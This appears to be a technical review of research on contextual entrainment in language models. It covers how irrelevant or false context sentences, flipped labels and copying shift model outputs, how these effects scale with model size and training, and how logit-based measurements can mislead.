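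The models were then told to avoid any theme or imagery connected with the secret word. For Opus 4.6, the guesser's accuracy fell to 25%, which is as informative as 75% because reversing the guesses would make most of them correct. When its secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and drives off at over ninety. The models easily withheld the word itself, but most overcorrected when they tried to withhold its meaning. Because they were told to suppress the secret, this result doesn't show that models hold back unsuitable words without being asked.

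Leakage also depends on how much freedom the task leaves the model. When asked for a short joke, Opus gave the same one about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so a guesser could not have learned anything from it.

"School bus driver" may be a reasonable guess if all we know about a man is that he likes yellow. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this explanation by giving the preference to somebody else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". It compared 246 such prompts with versions about a single person, using nine models that ranged from small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model still scored above 50% on the two-person prompts, and four of the nine leaked more on them than on the single-person versions.

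Chen and colleagues conclude that the presence of a concept is enough, and that this rules out the explanation that the model is building a coherent picture of one person. But the model could still be producing a coherent text. Writers seldom put two unconnected sentences side by side, so a reader who sees a sentence about Henry's koalas and then one about Michael's dinner may well expect a link. A model trained to continue human writing could have learned to supply one.

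The same pattern appeared with gender stereotypes. Models called a person female more often when the person "walked past" a place such as a cosmetics store than when the person was just walking down the street. Across female-associated concepts, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over female and male concepts, passing by had 73% of the effect of engaging with the concept, for instance by shopping at the store.

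### From Honda to Japanese

Leakage does little harm in questions about favourite foods, because they have no correct answer. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used factual queries, which do have correct answers. They took 27,600 unfinished statements from a dataset of 39 relations and paired each one with about 3,900 sentences from other relations, placed before it one at a time, which made 106 million pairs. One pair was "Honda Civic, produced by Honda. The original language of A Secret was". The model answered "French" without the sentence about Honda and "Japanese" with it.

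The experiment used base models from the Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia families. Adding an irrelevant sentence before the query changed 38.3% of the answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, but the model's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%. For Mistral, 48.0% of the answers changed and accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.3%. Accuracy can change much less than the answers do because it doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, and because gains on some queries offset losses on others. For "Alpha Island is a part of the continent of", the model answered "Alpha" with no added sentence, "Asia" after a sentence about Buddhism and "Europe" after one about Switzerland. All three answers are wrong, because the island lies off Antarctica, so these changes did not affect accuracy.

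Cheng and colleagues called a token context-based if the model ranked it in the top three with the added sentence but outside the top ten without it. A context-based token ranked first in about a quarter of Llama-3's pairs and a third of Pythia's. The proportion was nearly the same for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 as for the 8-billion one, so greater size didn't remove the effect.

They propose that the model takes a class of answer, such as a language, from the query and a feature, such as Japan, from the context, then combines the two into "Japanese". They checked 500 randomly chosen context-based tokens by hand and found that 84.4% belonged to the right class, 81.6% used an identifiable feature of the context and 71.0% did both.

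The 71% supports the explanation less than it may seem to, because two unrelated properties with frequencies of 84.4% and 81.6% would coincide in about 69% of cases anyway. A model would also be expected to answer a question about languages with a language. The 81.6% is the informative number, because it shows that the intruding answers are usually related to the added sentence. A statistical test also found that particular answers go with particular contexts, but some of that association is built in, because Cheng and colleagues picked the answers for having appeared after those contexts.

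Copying doesn't explain "Japanese", since the word isn't in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues note that when the prompt already contains a word of the right class, the model becomes more likely to copy it. The prompt that puts the sentence about France before a query about Germany's capital is an example.

### Two competing pathways

Cheng and colleagues also converted the intermediate numbers at each of Llama-3's layers, the successive stages of its computation, into scores for words. The general word "languages" tended to score highest in the earlier layers, while the names of specific languages scored higher in later ones. This fits the idea that the model selects a class before a specific member of it.

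They next traced where the information in the answers came from. They blurred the words of the context or the query with random noise, then restored the original values at one place at a time to see which restorations brought an answer back. Information about the query's subject reached the end of the prompt through one route, and information about the context reached it through another, which became active from layer 17. Both routes were present whichever answer the model gave. In their account, the two compete and the stronger one determines the output.

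As a causal test, they took 1,000 prompts on which the model had given a context-based answer and blocked attention from the last position to the context at layers 17 and 24. The average probability of the context-based answer fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, and 465 of the 1,000 answers changed to one based on the query. Blocking attention at two random layers lowered the probability by only 4.5 points. The effect was less specific to the chosen layers in the reverse test. On prompts where the model had given the query-based answer, blocking attention to the query at layers 17 and 24 lowered that answer's probability by 8.4 points, compared with 5.7 points at random layers.

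These two routes don't correspond to copying and filtering. The route from the context carries the feature that becomes "Japanese", so it transmits meaning, and the route from the query promotes its own answer instead of blocking the other. Cutting off the context stops an inferred "Japanese", but it would also stop a copied "Honda". Cheng and colleagues worked with whole layers and left individual attention heads for later, whereas Feucht and colleagues separated token copying from meaning copying at the level of heads.

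### Finding a fact without matching words

In all of these experiments the context is irrelevant. Tests of long documents instead measure how well a model uses meaning when the context holds the answer. Typically the experimenter hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text and asks about it. If the question repeats words from the needle, a model can find the needle by matching them. NoLiMa, a benchmark from 2025, removes that help. One of its needles places a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

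This removes a different overlap from the one in the two-by-two table. The correct answer, the character's name, still appears in the text, so the model still has to copy it. But the question and the needle no longer share the wording that would tell the model which name to copy. Plain repetition favours every name in the text, and literal induction has no matching phrase to work from.

The twelve models in the original test, including GPT-4o, all accepted texts of at least 128,000 tokens, but their performance declined noticeably as the texts grew longer. Small open models still have this problem. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000, while Qwen3-4B dropped from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more conventional question-answering test, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from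 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. The two tests differ in more than word overlap, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much matching words help. Part of the difficulty seems to be finding the needle, because adjusting how the model encodes word positions to suit the query raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%.

NoLiMa scores only the answer, which a model could also guess from the names in the text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts some of NoLiMa's needles, hides them in texts of 10,000 to a million characters and requires models to cite the needle behind each answer. Some versions add a second needle that agrees with general knowledge or contradicts it, so the test can also check whether a model answers from the text or from what it learned in training.

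The content of the surrounding text matters as well as its length. *UNREAL* (2026) reports an experiment in which the passage with the answer was always present, and the other passages were either random or returned by a search for the question. The search results lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages did, and the gap widened as the number of passages grew. Passages that look relevant are more distracting than random ones, much as plausible rivals were for BERT.

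### Letters shown and letters put to use

An experiment can keep the tokens in a prompt fixed and change only what the prompt tells the model to do with them. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, using a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt showed the list but asked for an ordinary English story. Another presented the same pairs as the building blocks of an invented language and asked for a story in that language. A third asked for an English story without showing a list. They collected 50 stories per prompt from each model, and the table gives the rare pairs as a share of all letter pairs in the median story.

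| Model | No list | List shown, English requested | List shown, invented language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning switched on | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Zimmerman and colleagues removed surrounding English text from the outputs before calculating these figures. Without this step, Qwen's share in the invented language was only 7.6%, because it reasoned in English, but this was still higher than the 3.0% when the prompt merely included the list. A base Llama model hardly used the pairs, and its results didn't differ reliably between the two prompts with the list.

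Just showing the list made every model use the pairs more, which resembles contextual entrainment at the level of letters. In the three models in the table, the instruction to use the pairs had an effect 30 to 300 times as large, so a theory that models simply repeat what they have seen is badly incomplete. The experiment is less informative about filtering, because an English story contains almost none of these pairs anyway. Their low rate after the English prompt could mean either that the model filtered them out or that copying was weak.

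A translation task from the same study belongs in the cell where context and answer share a meaning but no token. The prompt described an invented language in words, and the correct answer consisted of digits and punctuation marks that the prompt didn't contain. For example, "two" had to become "2". About 17 rules applied at once. Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity to the answer key of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sometimes matched it exactly. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Models did much better on a similar task that used ordinary letters. The exact matches show that at least one model can preserve meaning when the prompt and answer share no characters, although unfamiliar symbols make this very hard.

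### Tests that need only generated text

Most of these designs, including the Leak-Rate, the secret-word stories, NoLiMa and the invented languages, work on closed commercial models because they need only the model's written output. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, an experimenter can count the changed answers from that output alone, but identifying context-based tokens requires the model's ten highest-ranked candidates. Chen and colleagues measured gender stereotypes in Gemini's written answers, but could compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" only in four open base models.

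Tests that rely only on text seldom reveal a change in the probability of an unlikely word. They therefore favour open-ended prompts, where many answers are about equally likely and a small influence can change which one the model gives. A Leak-Rate of 75% on favourite foods is weak evidence of how often the same model would get a capital city wrong.

### When meaning misleads

Relying more on meaning doesn't necessarily make a model easier to trust, because the use of meaning can also cause errors such as "Japanese". To produce that answer, the model has to represent that Honda is a Japanese company and that the answer should be a language. Both are correct, but the model combines them wrongly. Reducing its tendency to repeat tokens wouldn't prevent this error, and a model with less information about Honda might not make it.

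A semantic filter might not catch this error either. A filter that removed words of the wrong class would block "Honda" as the name of a language, but would let "Japanese" through. A filter for falsehoods would miss it, as it would miss "Paris", because the sentence about Honda is true. To catch it, a filter would have to detect that the car is irrelevant to the film, which the model failed to do when it used the context. Copying is also necessary when the context is good. On NoLiMa, a model that refused to repeat a name from the text would get every question wrong.

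Most entrainment studies score a distractor word that the context contains, and that score may not reflect a change in the model's answer. In the Honda example, the scored word would be "Honda", and its logit could stay the same while the answer changed from "French" to "Japanese".

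## How copying changes with model size and training

In a single model, many combinations of copying and filtering could produce the same rise in a distractor's logit. Measuring the rise across model sizes may help tell the two apart, because if they are separate functions, they may grow at different rates. The rise should then follow a different trend in contexts that call for filtering than in contexts that don't.

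### A power law for entrainment

Kukreja and colleagues looked for such trends in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and then in Pythia, another family of open models. They used the same four kinds of context as Niu and colleagues, except that their counterfactual statements contradict the correct answer to the query. Their four million or so prompts draw on the LRE dataset. For each kind of context they averaged the rise in the distractor's logit and fitted a power law to the averages:

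```
E(N) = a · N^b
```

Here N is the number of parameters and E is the average rise. The constant a sets the overall level, and the exponent b determines how the rise changes with size. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the rise by 10^b, so if b is zero, size makes no difference. The power law is a straight line with slope b on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

| Context | Distractor's rise, 111M → 13B | b in Cerebras-GPT (95% interval) | Effect of ten times the parameters | b in Pythia |
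|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 → 2.30 | -0.33 (-0.44 to -0.22) | × 0.47 | -0.26 |
| Related | 7.06 → 3.90 | -0.13 (-0.16 to -0.11) | × 0.73 | -0.09 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 → 4.61 | +0.09 (+0.05 to +0.13) | × 1.23 | +0.08 |
| Random | 0.82 → 1.97 | +0.22 (+0.14 to +0.30) | × 1.65 | +0.16 |

Compared with the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, a false statement in the largest raised the wrong answer about a quarter as much, while a random word gained more than twice as much. None of the intervals includes zero, and the four exponents have the same signs and order in Pythia as in Cerebras-GPT.

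The intervals are based on only seven points, one per model, although millions of prompts make each point precise. The points also don't follow the curve very smoothly. The random word's rise was 0.82, 0.89 and 0.87 in the three smallest models, doubled to 1.76 by 2.7 billion parameters, and then hardly changed. The rise after false statements fell to 2.46 by the same size and then also levelled off. The direction of the trends is fairly secure within this range, but extending the curves to the much larger models of December 2026 would be a guess.

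The Pythia exponents in the table come from a preprint and are based on six models, the smallest with 410 million parameters. The exponent for related contexts has a p-value of 0.011, just above the preprint's limit of 0.01 for strong evidence. For the conference version of July 2026, Kukreja and colleagues extended the Pythia range down to 14 million parameters, so the largest model is now over 850 times the size of the smallest, up from about 30 times. According to that version's abstract, the opposite trends still appear in both families.

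### A larger boost but a safer answer

Kukreja and colleagues also compared the distractor's gain with the gold token's. After a related fact, the distractor gained 5.71 more than the gold token in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and only 0.55 more in the largest. After a random word, the difference grew from 0.73 to 2.18. They conclude that larger models are relatively worse at ignoring arbitrary words.

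"Relatively" matters here because the larger models also start with a much stronger preference for the right answer. With the random word in the prompt, the gold token's average lead was 5.54 in the smallest model and 8.24 in the largest. So the largest model was less likely to answer "Telescope", even though it boosted that word more.

False statements interfered more with the correct answer. With "The capital of Germany is Munich." and similar contexts, the false answer had a higher average logit than the true one in six of the seven Cerebras-GPT models. The true answer was ahead only in the 13-billion-parameter model, by 1.03. In Pythia, the true answer was ahead at every size in the preprint, by 0.90 at 410 million parameters and 4.14 at 12 billion. Two families with similar exponents can therefore differ in whether the true or the false answer usually has the higher logit.

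### The argument for two functions

Kukreja and colleagues explain the opposite signs with two tendencies that both strengthen with model size, mechanical copying (which they call "context-driven pattern matching") and semantic filtering. Filtering doesn't apply to a random word, so the word's rise comes only from pattern matching and grows with model size. In false and related statements, filtering strengthens faster than pattern matching, so the net rise shrinks.

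This account depends on dividing the contexts into semantic and non-semantic ones. Kukreja and colleagues class irrelevant sentences as non-semantic, a group they describe as lacking propositional content. But "Dolphins are mammals." is a meaningful, true sentence that has no connection with the capital of Germany. The dividing line therefore seems to be relevance to the query rather than meaning. Their explanation of the irrelevant sentences is also inconsistent. They suggest in one place that such sentences partly engage the filter, which would explain why the exponent is lower for these sentences than for random words, but write in another that the filter doesn't engage.

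Another difficulty is that in the small models, false statements raised their distractor far more than random words did (9.69 compared with 0.82 at 111 million parameters). If copying were equally strong in both cases, the meaning of the false statement would have to increase the boost in these models rather than reduce it. Induction could explain this larger boost, because the false statement contains the whole query. The falling trend could then reflect weaker support for the false answer as well as stronger filtering.

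If a filter pushed the false answer's logit below the level that copying alone would give it, that logit could rise less than a random word's. In Cerebras-GPT at 13 billion parameters, the false answer still rose more, by 2.30 against 1.97 for the random word. In the largest Pythia model it rose less, by 2.06 against 2.78. This may be a sign of filtering, but the false answer, "Munich", is already likely without any context and the random word, "Telescope", isn't, so equal copying might not raise both logits equally.

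Kukreja and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look inside the models. Their exponents show that trends differ between contexts. Attributing this difference to two functions is an interpretation, and a single process that weighs each word by its fit could also produce exponents with opposite signs.

### Whole sentences give a partly different answer

Liu and Chu tested the effect of size using 20 newer models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from four families: Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3. They again measured the average gain in log-probability per token.

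With opinion statements as contexts, entrainment fell as models grew. In Qwen3 it dropped from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion, so each token became about 50 times as probable in the small model and about 29 times as probable in the large one. The decline is gentle, and a power law through those two points would have an exponent of about -0.04.

On factual questions, entrainment for true statements about another subject also fell with model size. These statements correspond to the related contexts of Kukreja and colleagues, so the two studies agree on them. The studies disagree about false statements. Entrainment for sentences like "Tokyo is part of France." rose slightly with size. Liu and Chu conclude that resistance to repeating a false statement is stronger in smaller models, whereas Kukreja and colleagues conclude that this resistance is up to four times stronger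 in the largest model.

There may be a second conflict. The opinion statements concerned a different survey question from the query, so they resemble the irrelevant sentences in the other study. Those distractors gained more with model size, not less. The comparison is loose, because two questions from the same survey are more closely related than topics such as dolphins and Germany.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement over false statements.

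- **The scored text.** Kukreja and colleagues scored only the wrong answer, whereas Liu and Chu averaged over the whole sentence. In "Tokyo is part of France." only one token out of six is false. If the gain for "France" fell by 2 in a larger model while the gain for each of the other five tokens grew by 0.5, the average would still rise slightly.
- **The query.** "The capital of Germany is" gives induction an exact match in the false statement, but "Which country is Tokyo in?" doesn't. Small models may have followed the exact repetition in the first case and had less to match in the second.
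- **The scale.** One study used logits and the other log-probabilities. A larger model may assign a false sentence a lower probability when there is no context, which leaves more room for a gain.
- **The models.** The newer families extend to more than five times the size of the largest Cerebras-GPT model. Liu and Chu don't specify which of the 20 models had instruction tuning, though they did switch off Qwen3's reasoning mode.

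Scoring "France" alone in the same 20 models, after both kinds of query, would show how much of the conflict comes from the scoring method. Until then, the finding that larger models are better at ignoring false claims has been shown only for one way of asking and scoring.

Liu and Chu also scored responses that were not in the prompt, and the effect of the context on these increased with model size. An opinion statement in the context raised the log-probability of a matching opinion on the actual question by 0.06 per token in the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.27 in the largest. For responses that did not address the question, the gain rose from roughly 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models of each family to 0.8–1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu suggest that small models depend more on repeating tokens, while larger ones give higher probability to anything similar to the context in topic or style.

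That fits the secret-word stories, in which larger Gemma models leaked more of a word's associations without using the word. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins and colleagues (2026) found that models adopt the style of a conversation more strongly than people do, but that larger models do so less than smaller ones, which is consistent with surface repetition weakening as models grow. The exception is Kukreja and colleagues' finding that the boost to random words grew with model size. Liu and Chu did not use single random words as contexts, so their results neither confirm nor contradict that finding.

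### Flipped labels

Older research on in-context learning seems to contradict the idea that larger models are better at rejecting false information. In this setup, the prompt contains worked examples of a task, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the examples, so that good reviews were labelled "negative", but scored the models' answers against the true labels. On a task with two labels, a model that ignores the flip keeps its usual accuracy, random guessing gives 50%, and a model that follows the flip perfectly scores 0%.

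The prompts contained 16 examples of each label. When all the labels were flipped, the average accuracy of small models across the datasets fell only slightly, while that of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The lowest accuracy among Google's PaLM models was 31%. PaLM is the cleaner test of size because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data, whereas OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002.

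The accuracy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. Wei and colleagues counted it as a small model because it behaved like one, which makes their general claim about size partly circular. By that standard, all the models Kukreja and colleagues used to measure entrainment are very small.

Kukreja and colleagues cite this work as evidence that pattern matching strengthens with size, but it is weak evidence for mechanical copying. "Positive" and "negative" appear equally often in the prompt, so plain repetition favours neither. To follow the flip, a model has to use a review's meaning to detect that it is good, then apply the prompt's rule by outputting the label that the examples attach to good reviews.

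The result also fits poorly with semantic filtering as they describe it. Flipped labels conflict with what a model has learned about good and bad reviews, yet larger models followed them more than smaller ones did. The amount of evidence in the prompt may explain the difference. Thirty-two consistent examples define an unusual labelling task, so it is reasonable to follow them, whereas a single sentence that gives Germany the wrong capital is more likely to be a mistake. As models grow, they could therefore get better both at adopting a new rule and at discounting one false claim.

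The instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never fell clearly below chance, even with all labels flipped. But they were better than the untuned versions at learning labels such as "foo" and "bar", which have no prior meaning to overcome. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both the use of prior knowledge and the learning of new labels, but strengthens the use of prior knowledge more. Tuning doesn't always prevent flipping, since text-davinci-002, which did flip its answers, belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family.

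### Later tests of flipped and repeated labels

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, obtained results consistent with the size effect on five language tasks with Llama models. They also derived the effect mathematically in two simplified settings. In one, a one-layer attention network learns to predict a number from a list of inputs. The rank of a weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in the data that the network can use, stands in for model size. The best low-rank network keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most and drops the rest, while a full-rank network uses them all. Noise in the dropped directions can't affect the smaller network, so the larger one is easier to distract. This derivation has no separate parts for copying and filtering, although a one-layer network is much simpler than a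 language model.

Later experiments weaken the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Its main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, and it concludes that such models can't learn flipped labels. But the rate counts only predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one. Because those two labels always differ, any model would score zero, including one that followed the flip perfectly.

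In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on film reviews after eight examples with correct labels and 47.4%, about chance, after eight with flipped ones. The flipped examples cancelled the model's usual labelling without reversing it, much like GPT-3 in the earlier work. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found a similar limit in LLaMA and Falcon models, which usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even with the largest number of examples tested.

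*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters improved at giving the flipped label on tasks such as hate-speech detection. This is a smaller effect than the near-complete reversal in text-davinci-002, but together with the fall to chance in Llama-3.1-8B, it suggests that the ability to learn flipped labels varies gradually with size, training and task, rather than appearing only in very large models.

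Giving every example the same label tests repetition more directly. In *In-Context Fixation*, Ming Liu (2026) gave six base models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) eight animal descriptions, each followed by "cat", and then described a dog. Accuracy was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when half the labels were "dog". A model could reasonably infer that the answer is always "cat", so Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of five tokens, such as "foo" and "vex". In the four models tested this way, the five tokens together received 42% to 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%.

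Ming Liu reports that larger models fixate more strongly on the labels in the prompt, based on the gap between accuracy with mixed labels and accuracy with one label. But accuracy with one label was 0% or 1% in five of the six models, so the gap mainly reflects how well each model did with mixed labels. The sixth, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, reached 12%, while the 1-billion-parameter version scored 0%. These results show that small models are strongly pulled towards the demonstrated labels, but not that the pull grows with size.

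### Copying before translating

Comparing finished models of different sizes doesn't show the order in which a single model acquires its abilities. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch on text in nine languages, half of it in English. They tracked its development by saving a checkpoint every 185 million tokens, for a total of 200 checkpoints over about 37 billion tokens.

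They tested each checkpoint on translating single words. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a new word to translate, such as "dance", for which the German "Tanz" or "tanzen" would be correct. The test covered 100 words in 72 combinations of source and target language. The two words in each example differed, so none of them showed copying. An English word and its Japanese translation usually share no tokens, but copying gives the right answer in 4.4% of all the pairs, as with "ala", which means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian.

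| Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | Copies of a word from the five examples peaked at 33.6% of outputs |
| 7.5 billion | Copies of the word to be translated became the more common kind |
| 7–15 billion | The two kinds of copying together reached up to 56.3% of outputs |
| 9.5 billion | When the task was to repeat a word, the model did so correctly 94.1% of the time |
| About 11 billion | The model first translated words that share no tokens with their translation |
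| About 37 billion | Translation accuracy was 32.1% at the end of the run |

The model's copying became more precise before it became less frequent. At first the model often repeated any word from the examples, and later it repeated the word it was supposed to translate. It learned to translate words that are identical in both languages first, then words that share some tokens with their translation, and words with no shared tokens last. Partial overlap could also cause errors. The model translated the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French as "irréparable" instead of "erroné", so it had copied the first letters and completed them as a French word with another meaning.

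The model's middle layers had nearly finished developing before its outputs showed it. Körner and colleagues found this by combining layers from different checkpoints without further training. They put the middle 6 layers of an earlier checkpoint between the bottom 10 and top 8 layers of the final one. The combined model reached 90% of the final translation accuracy with middle layers from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through the run, and 98% with middle layers from 25 billion. The original checkpoints from those points translated much less well.

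The outer layers account for some of the improvement. Every combination that included the final bottom layers did better than the unchanged checkpoint, while adding only the final middle layers did not help. The experiment therefore shows that the checkpoint's middle layers were largely ready, but not that the whole model could already translate. When a behaviour is missing from a model's outputs, one stage of the computation may be immature even though another stage the behaviour needs already works.

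This is one model, and its training was far from complete. A different list of words or mix of languages could shift the point at which translation starts. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) provides broader evidence that models pass through similar stages. It tracked 1,314 checkpoints from three architectures, with six training runs of each, and examined how far word frequency, short word sequences and similarity of meaning explain their predictions. But it studied word prediction in general, so it doesn't establish that copying errors peak before translation in other models.

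Copying can also continue inside a model as copied outputs become less common. Körner and colleagues converted the intermediate numbers at each layer into word scores and found that the layers that favoured the copied word early in training still did so at the end. By then, the correct translation's score had risen above the copied word's.

They then changed the strength of some of the parameters that determine what information the attention heads in the lowest three layers pass on. Doubling them in the final checkpoint almost tripled both kinds of copying. Halving them reduced copies of the word to be translated but had little effect on copies from the examples. It also lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, mainly on words for which copying helps.

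A separate analysis had linked a group of parameters in layers 6 to 9 to the suppression of copying. But both doubling and halving the group increased copying from the examples, so it doesn't simply suppress copying. Körner and colleagues think that the group mostly affects which word the model copies, and that as the model's general ability to translate develops, it helps to suppress wrong copies.

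## What distorts the measurements

The argument that copying and filtering are separate functions rests on how the rise in a distractor's logit changes with model size. But that rise can get larger or smaller even when copying and filtering don't change. Some causes lie in the scale of measurement and others in the prompts, which differ in more than meaning. Kukreja and colleagues published averages for Cerebras-GPT and Pythia that make it possible to check how much several of these causes matter.

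### A logit has no fixed zero

A rise in a single logit can be meaningless, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If a context raised every logit by 2, the entrainment of "Telescope" would be 2, but the model's output probabilities would stay the same.

A shift like this can easily arise. A model computes each logit by multiplying two lists of numbers, one that belongs to the token (its output embedding, e) and one that represents the prompt so far (the final hidden state, h). Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, point out that the average logit over the whole vocabulary is then the average embedding, m, multiplied by h. Because a context changes h, entrainment splits into two terms:

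```
logit of t       = e(t) · h
mean logit       = m · h
entrainment of t = (e(t) - m) · (h with context - h without)
                 +        m   · (h with context - h without)
```

The second term is the same for every token, so it adds to the measured entrainment without affecting any probability. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) states this invariance formally for a fixed hidden state. The restriction to a fixed hidden state matters here because the term can differ between the prompt with the context and the prompt without it.

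The constant also differs between models. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained small models with up to 221 million parameters at a range of learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. In ordinary models, the mean logit drifted far from zero at high learning rates. Two common remedies for unstable training kept it negative. A logit of 3.5 in one model therefore needn't mean the same as 3.5 in another.

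Cerebras-GPT may show such an offset. For each model, Kukreja and colleagues report eight average logits without context, one for the gold token and one for the distractor in each of four sets of prompts. All eight are higher in the 6.7-billion-parameter model than in the next smaller and larger models, at 2.7 and 13 billion. An offset shared by all tokens would raise all eight, but the averages can't rule out other causes.

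The margin is safer than a raw logit because subtracting one logit from another cancels any shift they share. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" as a measure, though they find it tends to work in practice. When measures disagree, they trust the difference between two logits most. They also warn that this difference can change because either token's logit moved, and that indiscriminate damage to the model will affect it. A context that merely disrupts the model would lower the gold token's logit and shrink the margin without any copying.

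It helps to report the changes in the distractor's logit and the gold token's logit separately. In the largest Cerebras-GPT model, a random word reduces the margin by 2.18, and the distractor's rise accounts for 1.97 of that. In the smallest model, a false statement raises the distractor's logit by 9.69, but it also raises the gold token's by 3.20. The two logits alone can't show whether the gold token's gain is a shared shift or whether the sentence made all capital cities more likely. Scoring a third word that appears nowhere in the prompt would help. If "Microscope" rises as much as "Telescope" after the context "Telescope.", the rise isn't copying.

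### Baselines that move with model size

Entrainment is the logit with the context minus the logit without it, so it can fall because the first fell or because the second rose. Kukreja and colleagues dismiss the second possibility. They report that distractor logits without context show no consistent scaling, with R² (the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for) below 0.25 and p above 0.1, and conclude that the trends come entirely from the context.

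Kukreja and colleagues' own averages contradict this for false statements. Without any context, the logit of the false answer was 3.65 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 6.19 in the largest. A power law fitted to the seven values has an exponent of about +0.14, an R² of 0.83 and a p-value of 0.004. This meets their criteria for strong evidence of a power law, which are an R² above 0.8 and a p-value below 0.01. The same fitting method reproduces their published exponent of -0.33 for entrainment, so the method isn't the source of the discrepancy.

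The fit is weak for related distractors (R² = 0.38, p = 0.14). No power law of this form can fit the irrelevant and random distractors, because their baseline logits are negative and a power law with a positive constant can't produce negative values.

The next table splits the change in entrainment between the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models into its two sources.

| Context | Change in entrainment | Due to the logit with context | Due to the logit without context | Share due to the baseline |
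|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | -7.39 | -4.86 | -2.54 | 34% |
| Related | -3.16 | -2.71 | -0.45 | 14% |
| Irrelevant | +1.59 | +1.14 | +0.45 | 28% |
| Random | +1.15 | +0.57 | +0.57 | 50% |

Changes in baseline probability exaggerate both trends. About a third of the apparent gain in resistance to false statements comes from the false answer being more likely to begin with, and half of the apparent growth in copying random words comes from those words being less likely to begin with.

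These shares depend on the endpoints. If the comparison stopped at 6.7 billion parameters, where the baseline of the false answer is 7.66, the share for false statements would be 58%. The shares also differ by model family. In Pythia, the baseline accounts for 28% of the fall after false statements. The baseline of random words hardly changes (1.86 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest), so nearly all of the growth for random words comes from the logit with the context.

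The drift probably occurs because larger models have learned more about which words are plausible names of capitals, such as "Munich" but not "Telescope". In Cerebras-GPT, the gap between the two kinds of distractor, measured without any context, grew from 5.35 in the smallest model to 8.46 in the largest. If a word that is already plausible gains less from being mentioned, this widening gap would make the two trends diverge even if copying and filtering stayed the same. One control is to group prompts by how far the distractor starts behind the gold token and compare models only within the same group.

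### The opposite trends survive in the margin

The main result holds despite both problems. The table shows how much of the gold token's lead each context removed, and a shift shared by all tokens doesn't change that lead.

| Context | Margin lost, 111 million parameters | Margin lost, 13 billion parameters | Published exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 6.50 | 1.07 | -0.39 |
| Related | 5.71 | 0.55 | -0.51 |
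| Irrelevant | 2.97 | 4.44 | +0.10 |
| Random | 0.73 | 2.18 | +0.27 |

The signs for the margin are the same as for the distractor's logit, and none of the four 95% intervals includes zero. The order changes slightly, because the loss now shrinks faster for related statements than for false ones. The choice between logit and margin therefore doesn't create the divergence between the context types, so anyone who doubts the divergence has to look for its cause in the prompts.

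The trend for irrelevant sentences is more fragile because it depends on the scale used. Larger models lost more logits to these sentences, but they also started with a larger lead. As a fraction of the lead without context, the loss was nearly the same, at 47% in the smallest model and 43% in the largest. For random words, the fraction rose from 12% to 21%. Both scales are defensible. A loss of 2 logits divides the odds of the right answer over the distractor by about 7.4, whatever the starting lead, but the fraction better shows how close the model came to a wrong answer.

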